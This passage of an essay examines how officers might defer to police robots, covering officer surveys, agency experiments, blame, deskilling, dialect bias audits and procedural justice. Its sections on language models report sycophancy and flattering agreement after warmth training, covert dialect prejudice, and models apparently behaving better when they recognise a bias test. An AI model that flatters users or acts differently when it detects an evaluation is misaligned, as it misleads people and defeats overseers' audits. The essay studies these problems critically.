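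An officer's overall acceptance rate can hide unequal treatment of ethnic groups. Suppose a robot recommends detaining 50 men from an ethnic minority and 50 from the majority. One officer follows 40 of the recommendations in each group. Another follows 48 for the minority and 32 for the majority. Both accept 80% of the recommendations, but only the second officer treats the groups differently. A police force would have to count overrides separately for each group to notice this.

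Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested both patterns in three Dutch experiments. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, 904 participants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, but they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made the civil servants more careful.

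The Kentucky results look like selective adherence, since judges departed from a lenient default more often when the defendant was Black. They don't prove it, because the judges may have reacted to facts about the defendants that the data did not include. An officer who already distrusts men without papers may use a robot's recommendation to detain mainly as a respectable reason for what he wanted to do anyway. The officer at the railway station, however, wanted to release the man, so if he follows the robot, he is deferring in the ordinary sense.

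### What officers think of robot partners

*Attitudes Toward AI‑powered Robots in Policing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of officers on this subject, asked 1,194 police officers in a provincial capital in northern China which kind of robot they would support. In May 2025, each officer watched two simulated 30-second videos. One showed a friendly-looking humanoid "service robot" doing community work, including comforting a little girl who had lost her parents. The other showed a "crime-fighting robot" meeting a suspicious person in a dark alley, using facial recognition and gathering intelligence. The officers then answered the same seven questions about each robot, for a total score between 7 and 42.

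Officers supported both robots, but preferred the crime-fighting one by 32.01 to 31.45. The difference is statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.145), at 0.08 points per question on a six-point scale. Support for one robot was also strongly correlated with support for the other (0.81). The preference is therefore weak evidence of whether officers care how kind a robot seems, especially as the two robots also did different jobs.

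Chen and colleagues found more support among officers who said they had more knowledge of AI or training in it, and among those who felt their organisation supported its use. They had expected stressed officers to be less supportive, but after accounting for the other factors, they found these officers slightly more so. The tired officer at the railway station might therefore welcome a robot, but the survey did not cover whether he would follow its advice. The researchers recruited officers through police chat groups and could not calculate a response rate, so other Chinese officers may have different views.

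Ivan Sun, one of the researchers, is working with Northumbria University on a similar survey of 500 to 1,000 British officers. Elliott describes the plan in *'Robocops' could patrol Britain's streets within three years, police experts say* but reports no results. Sun expects British officers to worry more about privacy and the law than Chinese officers do, but still to support the technology.

### What a humane manner could add

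None of the tools in these field studies had a humane manner. VioGén produces a risk level, IPIC a list of cases, and facial recognition two pictures and a number. Officers can hardly have followed them because they seemed kind. The field evidence therefore shows that a machine can narrow discretion without warmth, but not whether warmth would narrow it further.

For that to happen, officers would have to treat the robot's manner as evidence about its judgement. The officer at the railway station does this when he thinks such a patient robot would recommend detention only as a last resort. An officer who regards the soft voice as a setting chosen by the manufacturer would have no reason to draw that conclusion from it. Participants in the Tel Aviv experiments rated a polite guard as fairer, but they were not making a decision that they could have left to the guard.

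A humane manner can also increase deference only if officers sometimes reject the machine's recommendations. If Spanish police already accept 95% of scores, a friendlier VioGén could raise the figure by five percentage points at most. South Wales operators rejected 70% of alerts even after their system had improved, so manner could in principle make a much bigger difference there. But they rejected alerts because they could see that the two faces were different, and a courteous voice would not change that. A humane manner is more likely to matter when the officer has little to check the recommendation against, as when a robot flags a man as possibly deceptive.

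Onlookers could add to the pressure on the officer, since it is awkward to overrule the politer robot in front of a crowd. This pressure would probably be stronger when the robot recommends mercy, because an officer who then detains the man also looks harsh. When the robot recommends detention, the crowd might well side with an officer who lets the man go.

A lenient recommendation could therefore give an officer more freedom to be merciful. If the robot at the station recommends release, the officer no longer has to write an explanation for letting the man go. If the man later commits an offence, the officer might face four hours of questions instead of ten. With the same 5% risk, the expected questioning time falls from 30 minutes to 12. An officer who already wanted to be merciful would find it easier, much as the Kentucky judges did when they had a recommendation to point to.

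This works only if the machine can recommend leniency. Facial recognition alerts can't, and news accounts don't describe the traffic robots in Hangzhou doing so either. The department would also have to accept the robot's advice as a defence when a release goes wrong. The officer would still need to be able to release people when the robot recommends detention, or he could be lenient only when the robot recommended it.

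A lenient default can also harm people if officers stop questioning it. A low VioGén risk score spares a man police attention, but it also reduces protection for the woman he has threatened. An officer who has just listened to her may have good reason to think the score is too low, but he could be less likely to raise it if the machine delivers it in a gentle, reassuring voice.

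## Responsibility and skill in officers who work beside a robot

After five years of working beside the robot, the officer at the railway station could feel less responsible for what happens to the people he stops and be worse at handling them alone, even if no single decision ever looked like a mistake. Most of the evidence on responsibility comes from students and cadets in short experiments. The evidence on skill comes mainly from doctors, school pupils and programmers, so applying it to police officers takes some guesswork.

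### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists use "sense of agency" to mean the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt, but people like to claim good results and disown bad ones, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

A less direct method relies on time estimates. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. People tend to judge the gap shorter when they acted intentionally than when they were passive (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*). If the real gap is 500 milliseconds, someone might guess 350 after pressing the key himself and 450 after a machine has pushed his finger down. Researchers call this shortening intentional binding, and treat a smaller effect as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.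 Participants can't easily fake it, but the method covers only the half-second after an action.

Neither method measures moral or legal responsibility. An officer may feel fully in control as he handcuffs a man and still think the robot made the decision.

### Acting when a robot could have acted

In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had 30 people play a game in which a balloon swelled towards a pin. Participants could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. They lost points when they stopped it, but fewer the later they did so, and they lost the most if it burst. In half the game, a small robot called Cozmo sat opposite with its own cube, and participants lost nothing if Cozmo stopped the balloon. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had over the number of points lost.

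In rounds where participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control at 6.50 when they played alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted but didn't. Worse results can't explain the drop, because participants lost slightly fewer points beside Cozmo.

In a second experiment, a faulty air pump replaced the robot. It sometimes broke down before the balloon burst, which helped the participant just as Cozmo had. Ratings were 5.82 with a working pump and 5.72 with the faulty one, not a significant difference. In a third experiment, ratings dropped about as much beside Cozmo as beside a human partner. Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people treat the robot as an agent with intentions, and that imagining what it might do interferes with planning their own action.

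The comparison with the pump is weaker than it looks, because it involves different groups of people and the researchers report no direct test of whether the drops differed. The drop was 0.27 points with the robot and 0.10 with the pump. The researchers also found no significant link between how likeable, humanlike or intelligent participants thought Cozmo was and how much control they felt. That analysis included only 26 people, so it could have missed a modest link, but so far there is no sign that a kind robot weakens the sense of agency more than a plain one.

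People can also feel that a robot's actions are partly their own. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, found this with the humanoid robot iCub, and the effect was larger in participants who more readily attributed intentions to robots. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, link the feeling of acting jointly with a robot to seeing it as intentional. An officer who regards the robot as a well-meaning partner might therefore think "we detained him". He could feel less responsible than if he had acted alone, but more responsible than if he thought of the robot as separate equipment.

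### Cadets who shared a decision with a machine

Salatino and colleagues tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who played drone operators in a simulated battle. If a cadet left an enemy alone, the enemy killed five allied soldiers. An attack killed the enemy but sometimes put 10, 20 or 30 allies at a 10% to 50% risk of death. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, for example, an attack would kill four allies on average, so attacking was the less deadly choice. With 30 allies at the same risk, it would kill six.

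The cadets worked with three levels of help: a basic visual aid that showed which allies were close to the enemy, a risk scale that added an estimate of the danger to them, and a recommendation on whether to attack. After each block of trials, cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100.

| Help from the machine | Rated responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
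|---|---|---|
| Visual aid only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets rated their responsibility 25 points lower with the recommendation than with the visual aid, but their time judgements did not change significantly. The time measure could pick up other differences, since cadets judged the gap at about 381 milliseconds after the dilemmas and about 354 after trials without one. The advice may have left their immediate feeling of control intact and changed only what they thought about it afterwards. They may also have been accurately reporting that they had help. This was a pilot study, and the machine was software with no body or manner.

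The cadets did not attack significantly more or less often when they had a recommendation. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra likewise found that image-recognition AI had no significant influence on decisions to shoot in simple situations where people trusted their own senses. A police force that checked only its officers' decisions could therefore miss a change in how responsible they felt for those decisions. The change might matter later, since Salatino and colleagues cite research by Caspar and colleagues in which a stronger sense of agency went with more prosocial decisions.

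Rejecting advice may feel different from following it. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study that did not involve machine advice, found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. If the officer at the station takes the robot's recommendation as an order, he may release the man without feeling that the mercy was entirely his own. However, he is legally free to reject the recommendation, unlike a cadet who has been given an order.

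### Less attention behind a reliable partner

People often make less effort in a team than alone, particularly when nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists call this social loafing. To see whether it also happens when people work with robots, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others believed that an industrial robot arm had already inspected the boards, and they saw its marks around the defects. The robot marked the defects correctly for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five.

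Students in the robot group found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered nearly all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the robot group kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw.

The robot was still useful, because a robot and a student together missed fewer defects than either would have alone. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects. Students working alone found 84% of those five, and at that rate a student would have missed about 15 of the 96. Together, the robot and a student missed about 1.7, assuming the student left the robot's correct marks in place. If the student had checked as carefully as those working alone, they would have missed only 0.8, about half as many.

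An officer could likewise walk the whole platform after the robot has scanned it and notice very little, though his supervisor would see a complete patrol in the log. The problem could also grow as the robot improves. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, which studied pairs of people, reports that loafing is more likely when people work after a partner who performs well. However, Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people packed gift bags just as well with a robot as alone, though they reported less effort.

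### Who gets the blame

An officer who feels less responsible may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Designers give the machine most of the control and keep a person to supervise it. When the machine fails, often in an unusual situation with little time to react, investigators find a person who could in theory have stepped in. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

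A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Some people in Arizona were angry enough to attack other self-driving cars and harass their passengers, according to *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022).

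Feier and colleagues' own experiment suggests the opposite. They had 149 participants at a German university solve puzzles that determined another person's pay. Participants could use their own answers or delegate, to another human in one group and to an equally accurate algorithm in the other. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

In the algorithm group, the people affected gave an average of €1.30 to participants who had delegated to the algorithm and failed, and €0.85 to those who had relied on their own work and failed (p = 0.041). In the human group, where participants could delegate to a person, the averages were €0.83 and €0.73, which did not differ significantly. Delegating to the algorithm therefore seems to have shielded people from punishment, though the researchers did not test whether it did so significantly better than delegating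 to a human. They had deliberately given the algorithm no name, face or voice.

The experiment doesn't refute Elish, because its participants handed over the whole task and nobody expected them to watch the algorithm and correct it. The officer at the station does have that duty, so he is more like the safety driver. Joo's participants likewise gave a large share of the blame to the people who had a say in the final decision. An officer could therefore pay less attention because the decision no longer feels like his, and others could still blame him for it.

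Some people may use a machine because it makes a bad act easier. Feier and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, a difference that was not significant. But in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. Those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. So were people who normally care more about others, possibly because they have more guilt to avoid.

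How people instruct the machine also matters. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) describes 13 experiments by a team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which over 8,000 people took part and acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. In one version, participants only set the machine a general goal, and between 12% and 16% of them stayed honest, according to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*. Police commanders also set general goals. A commander who tells a robot to "keep the station safe" never has to order anybody to detain men without papers, but the robot may still detain them. Locking someone up is much more serious than cheating in an experiment, so commanders might be more careful than the participants were.

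### A robot that records misconduct

So far the robot has either made officers' behaviour worse or not changed it. Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, suggests that autonomous systems could improve behaviour by working in a team with soldiers, independently monitoring everyone's conduct and reporting human rights violations. A soldier who expects to be reported might not hit a prisoner, even if his comrades would keep quiet about it.

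Nobody has tested this with a robot in a police patrol, but body cameras are a close comparison. In Rialto, California, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2015) randomly assigned shifts to have cameras or not for a year. Officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras. However, the department was small and recorded only 25 uses of force across all shifts.

A much larger trial in Washington DC did not show the same benefit. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, studied more than 2,000 officers, some of whom were randomly assigned cameras. The cameras had no statistically significant effect on the use of force or on complaints. Officers without cameras sometimes worked beside colleagues who had them, which could have hidden part of an effect. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that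 officers behave better whenever a machine records them.

The cameras differ from Arkin's robot in ways that could make the robot more effective. An officer usually controls his own camera. Ariel and colleagues (2016) combined ten trials and found that force fell by 37% where officers followed the rules on recording and rose by 71% where they chose when to record. The trials did not randomise whether officers obeyed the rules, so those who obeyed may have been more careful and less violent anyway. But a robot that recorded everything would remove the choice. It would also film the officer from outside, while a camera on his chest mostly films the other person.

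A camera also just stores footage, which supervisors may never watch, whereas Arkin's robot would have to recognise misconduct and report it. It might mistake an officer restraining a suicidal man for one assaulting him, and a few false reports could turn officers against it. Even accurate reports would not deter misconduct if the department ignored them. Officers might also learn to send the robot out of sight before they hit someone.

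The robot at the railway station would have a further problem because it also gives advice. If it reported both violence and rejected recommendations, it could discourage an officer from beating a man, but also from letting him go when the robot recommends holding him, a decision the officer may already have to explain in writing. A robot that only recorded would not have this problem.

### Vallor's argument about moral skill

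The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that autonomous systems could cause "moral deskilling" in soldiers. She starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire good moral judgement through practice. A soldier can memorise the rule against excessive force, but he learns what is excessive by facing many different situations and seeing how his choices turn out. If a machine makes those choices, soldiers don't get that practice, so recruits may never acquire the judgement and experienced soldiers may lose it.

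An older officer may have learned from hundreds of conversations how a frightened man's story differs from a liar's. If a robot holds all the conversations, a recruit could finish five years of service without learning this. He would then be less able to notice when the robot misjudges someone, even though supervising it would be his job.

The argument depends on practice making officers better, which it doesn't always do. Since mistaken detentions rarely come to light, an officer may grow more confident without improving. If his colleagues treat suspects with contempt, he may practise doing the same. Such an officer might lose very little moral skill if a machine took over his encounters, because he had little to begin with. It is also unclear how fast moral judgement fades. People forget a foreign language much sooner than they forget how to ride a bicycle, and patience with a drunk man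 could fade at either rate.

### Measured losses of skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from endoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the video during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth.

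The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying, but the study was not a randomised trial. The patients examined without AI after it was introduced may have differed from those examined before, and the doctors may have been busier.

Randomised trials have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower than that group in a later exam taken without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for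 those without.

The endoscopists may have lost a skill they already had, whereas the pupils and programmers failed to acquire a new one. A police force could face the first problem in veterans and the second in recruits. But all three studies concern technical skills, such as finding an adenoma or solving an equation, which have right answers and don't require people to control their temper.

There is little evidence on moral judgement and de-escalation. De-escalation can at least be taught. Engel and colleagues (2022) found that recorded uses of force fell by about 28% after police in Louisville, Kentucky, received de-escalation training. That doesn't show that officers would lose the skill if a robot did the talking. To find out, researchers would have to test how well officers handle angry people without the robot, before and after months of working with it.

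### Whether a machine could teach restraint

Vallor allows that technology could also improve moral skill, depending on its design. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes military AI used as a tool, as a coach and as an enforcer of rules such as those that protect civilians. A coaching robot at the station could let the officer question the man first, then ask the officer why he thought the man was lying. The officer would get the practice that Vallor values, and more feedback than most officers receive now.

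The Turkish trial gives this idea some support. Another group of pupils used a version of the chatbot that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers. They did even better on practice problems, and in the exam they scored about the same as pupils who had never used AI. The hints prevented most of the harm, but they didn't leave pupils better at mathematics without the machine. A coach for officers would have to achieve more than that and also criticise them, which a chatbot designed to please its user may not do.

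An officer might also learn by watching the robot. *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, lists being a "role model" among the ways machines can influence people's ethics, and a courteous robot could be a good one. Tossell and colleagues found that advice to protect civilians changed many cadets' choices in an imaginary war, but the cadets answered immediately, so the study can't show whether they learned anything lasting.

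An officer can learn from a robot which words calm someone down, but the robot is never frightened or tired, so it can't show him how to say them when he is frightened or at the end of a double shift. He would probably learn more about that from an older colleague who has been afraid on the same platform and kept his voice down.

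## When a humane manner and a humane decision come apart

An experienced officer who keeps his voice down when he is afraid probably also makes calmer decisions, because both depend on the same self-control. Contempt can make an officer both rude to a man and quick to lock him up. An officer's manner is therefore some evidence about his decisions. But a robot's manner and its recommendations need not have a common cause, because one engineer can write its courteous phrases while another sets the threshold at which it recommends detention.

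A robot's soft voice is evidence that it makes good decisions only if robots that decide well are more likely to have soft voices than robots that decide badly. If the robot runs on a language model, a soft voice could even be a bad sign, because training a model to sound warm can make its answers less accurate.

### Warmth training and wrong answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations. The instructions, given in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), were to keep every factual detail while validating the user's feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend. They then trained the models on the rewritten replies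 and put the same questions to the original and warm versions.

| Subject of the questions | Average rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

Error rates, which had ranged between 4% and 35%, rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives rises of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026), most models' answers identify the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack as a hoax, but a warm model's answer may describe coughing as "an interesting response".

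The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It did not change significantly when the user was angry. If a police robot had the same weakness, a crying man might get worse answers from it than an angry one. The officer's own remarks could also make its answers worse. The gap was 12.1 points when a message combined a false belief with an emotion, compared with 6.8 when it contained neither. An officer who tells the robot that he has had a terrible night and is sure the man is lying expresses an emotion and, if he is wrong, a false belief.

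Retraining in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower to 3 points higher than those of the originals. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

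Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to avoid hurting someone, and that models learn to do the same. If so, developers might prevent this by training models on replies that are both warm and honest, such as those of skilled therapists. The five models in the study date from 2024, and an independent replication on 2026 models would show whether newer training methods already prevent it.

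A police force might not notice the loss of accuracy, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge. Users may also be misled, since participants in Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot experiment rated the warmest versions as slightly more competent than the coldest.

### A partner that approves of everything

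Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models approved of what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. When given 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

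Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effect on users. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

| Experiment | How much more participants felt in the right after approval | How much less willing they were to repair the relationship |
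|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict | 25% | 10% |

Participants nevertheless trusted the approving AI more. In the conversations about real conflicts, they rated its ability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher than the disapproving AI's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again.

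These figures compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, rather than with no response. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving version making people more contrite. But the approving version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

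The adviser's approval made participants feel more right and less willing to make amends. A friendly tone made no significant difference to either outcome, so a robot with a flat voice could presumably have the same effects. The effects were stronger among participants who thought the adviser was objective, as people often think machines are.

Suppose a different officer is on duty at the railway station, and the man without papers has talked back to him. The officer tells the robot that he wants to take the man in, and the robot gently replies that the officer's caution is understandable. If the officer responds as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did, he will feel surer that he is right and be less inclined to apologise if the man's papers turn up. The man bears the consequences by going to a cell, whereas the participants were risking their own friendships.

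The robot's agreement is worth less the more often it echoes the officer. Suppose the officer is right 70% of the time, the robot's own judgement is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the robot always gives its own judgement, its agreement raises the chance that the officer is right from 70% to 90% (0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06)). If it echoes him half the time, the figure is 78%. If it always echoes him, the figure stays at 70%, and its agreement only makes him more confident.

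### Favourable words and harsher verdicts

A model can also describe a group favorably and judge its members harshly. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this with 12 models, the newest being GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They gave each model statements in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the speaker was like. One statement began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in African American English and "I am so happy" in Standard American English. The prompts never mentioned race.

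When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, but the adjectives were all negative when the models had only text in African American English to judge from. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict speakers of the dialect, and in murder cases they were significantly more likely to sentence them to death. Training with human feedback, which developers use partly to stop models producing racist text, had improved what the models said about African Americans without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

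The models probably learned this prejudice from people. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners judged a Black speaker who gave an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker used African American English. If an officer shares this prejudice, the machine's recommendation will seem to confirm his own impression.

Those models are now old, but more recent tests still find dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness, using 2,019 pairs that differed in dialect but had the same meaning. All three favoured Standard American English, most strongly on how articulate the tweets seemed (Cohen's d of about 0.6 to 0.7). The bias mostly grew when a model rated both tweets together, and for DeepSeek-V3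 the average effect rose by about half. A police robot might make this kind of comparison when two men give conflicting accounts of who started a fight.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialects in these comparisons made two of the models more biased, so a model may not treat a group favourably even when the group is openly named. When they retrained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings, the gap shrank for some traits and grew for others.

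*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports a much smaller bias. Abdullah and Orji measured how strongly ten models associated would-be tenants, neighbours and roommates with words such as "shady". Speakers of African American English and Nigerian Pidgin attracted more negative words than speakers of Standard American English, but the effects were tiny (d = 0.18 and 0.12) and only modestly larger than those of trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Formal Nigerian English attracted fewer negative words than Standard American English, so the models were responding to a dialect's prestige as well as to where its speakers come from.

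Writing in dialect doesn't always lead to worse treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two models almost never refused requests in African American English or Singaporean English, but refused more often when a user wrote in standard English and said he was Black. The answers to dialect speakers were also less sanitised, which could mean franker information or more offensive text.

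*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the person's name on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Whether the model rated applications one at a time or ranked them mattered about as much as the applicant's race or gender.

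Models may also behave better when a test is obvious. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes research on charitable aid in which disparities were several times larger when the researchers disguised the test. This is consistent with models recognising tests for bias, although, according to the paper, the evidence for such recognition depends on how researchers ask about it.

A model that passes a test with names could therefore still fail one with dialects. This matters for the man at the railway station, who starts talking before anyone knows his name. None of these newer tests required a model to give a verdict on a defendant, so they don't show whether current models would still convict speakers of African American English more often.

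### Telling three failures apart

A courteous robot can be biased or incompetent, or it can follow a harsh rule. In an invented example, a police force tests three robots with the same soft voice. It gives each robot 500 pairs of interviews in which a suspect says the same thing in African American English and in Standard American English. It also checks 500 of each robot's identifications against fingerprints. Finally, it gives each robot the files of 100 men stopped without papers. A panel of experienced officers would detain 35 of these men.

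| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where it would detain only the speaker of African American English | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| Pairs where it would detain only the speaker of Standard American English | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong identifications out of 500 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| Men without papers it would detain out of 100 | 37 | 36 | 100 |

Robot A is biased. Its recommendation changed with the dialect in 50 pairs. If the changes were random, about 25 would go each way, and a split as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The total number of detentions looks normal, so the force would have missed the bias if it had counted only those. The force should repeat the test with names and other cues, because a model may react to one and not another. Matched interviews also can't reveal bias in whom the robot approaches, so the force would have to check its patrol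 records for that.

Robot B is incompetent. It treats the two dialects alike but misidentifies 12% of people. An outcome audit, which compares a machine's judgements with what later proves true, easily reveals this when fingerprints can confirm identity. A prediction that a man will abscond is harder to audit, because if he is detained, no one can find out whether he would have absconded. In minor cases, the force could release a random sample of the people the robot recommended detaining and see how many turn up in court. The audit should include cases in which people are distressed or officers state mistaken beliefs, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that errors rose most under those conditions.

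Robot C makes few mistakes and shows no sign of dialect bias. It would detain all 100 men because somebody programmed it to recommend detention for anyone without papers. It is working as intended, so better training data would not help. The comparison with officers shows how harsh the rule is. Reading the rule would also show this, if the manufacturer disclosed it.

That comparison can't show who is right. The officers may have released men they happened to like, or been too lenient with dangerous ones. The force could ask independent reviewers to judge whether each disputed detention was proportionate, without telling them whether a robot or an officer had recommended it. It should also give the officers the matched interviews, because Robot A might be less biased than they are.

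Real robots may combine these failures, and a single encounter is unlikely to reveal any of them. The officer at the railway station hears one recommendation about one man. He can check whether there is a warrant, but he can't know what the robot would have recommended if the man had spoken differently.

### What courtesy is worth

Courtesy matters even when it is no guide to the quality of the decision. A man with a genuine warrant against him has to go to the police station, but nobody needs to humiliate him on the way. Insults are harmful in themselves, so a robot that spares people insults does some good even if its recommendations are no better than an officer's.

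Courtesy may also make people more cooperative. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler drew on interviews with Chicago residents to argue that people's willingness to obey depends heavily on whether they think the authorities act fairly. Researchers call fairness in how authorities treat people and reach decisions "procedural justice". It usually includes letting people give their side, applying rules neutrally, showing respect and having trustworthy motives.

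Roadside experiments have had mixed results, so it is uncertain how much a police force would gain from better manners alone. In *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, to use a script in which officers explained the test, invited drivers' views and thanked them. Drivers who heard the script thought better of the police. But when MacQueen and Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland during the festive road safety campaign of 2013–14, drivers' satisfaction fell compared with places where officers worked as usual.

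A robot could recite the Queensland script as reliably as any officer, and probably more reliably than an officer at the end of a double shift. But respect is only one part of procedural justice. Asking a man for his side of the story is a pretence if nothing he says can change the robot's recommendation. Robot C could let all 100 men speak without interrupting, thank each of them, and then recommend that officers detain them all.

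Cooperation is not always good for the person who cooperates. If a man without papers goes quietly because the robot has been polite, the officer's job is easier and nobody gets hurt. But the man may have given up an argument that would have persuaded the officer to let him go.

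## Whether an officer should defer to a machine that does better

Politeness is a bad reason to defer to a robot, though a good record of decisions might be a better one. Suppose the robot at the railway station made more humane decisions than officers on average, detaining fewer people unnecessarily without releasing more who went on to hurt someone. Nobody has shown that any police robot does this. If one did, an officer who still preferred his own judgement would need a reason, because his mistakes can put someone else in a cell.

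### Raz on authority

The strongest case for deferring comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that subjecting one's will to an authority can be justified only if the authority serves the people who follow it. *The Service Conception* explains his main condition, the normal justification thesis, which is that a person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to him by following the authority than by not following it. For the officer, those reasons include the man's liberty, the safety of anyone he might hurt and the legal limits. Deciding correctly must also matter more than deciding for oneself, which seems true of detention but may not be true of choosing a husband.

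Raz also thought that an authority's decision should replace a person's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. In a passage Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Raz says that when two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, "they ought to do as he says because he says so".

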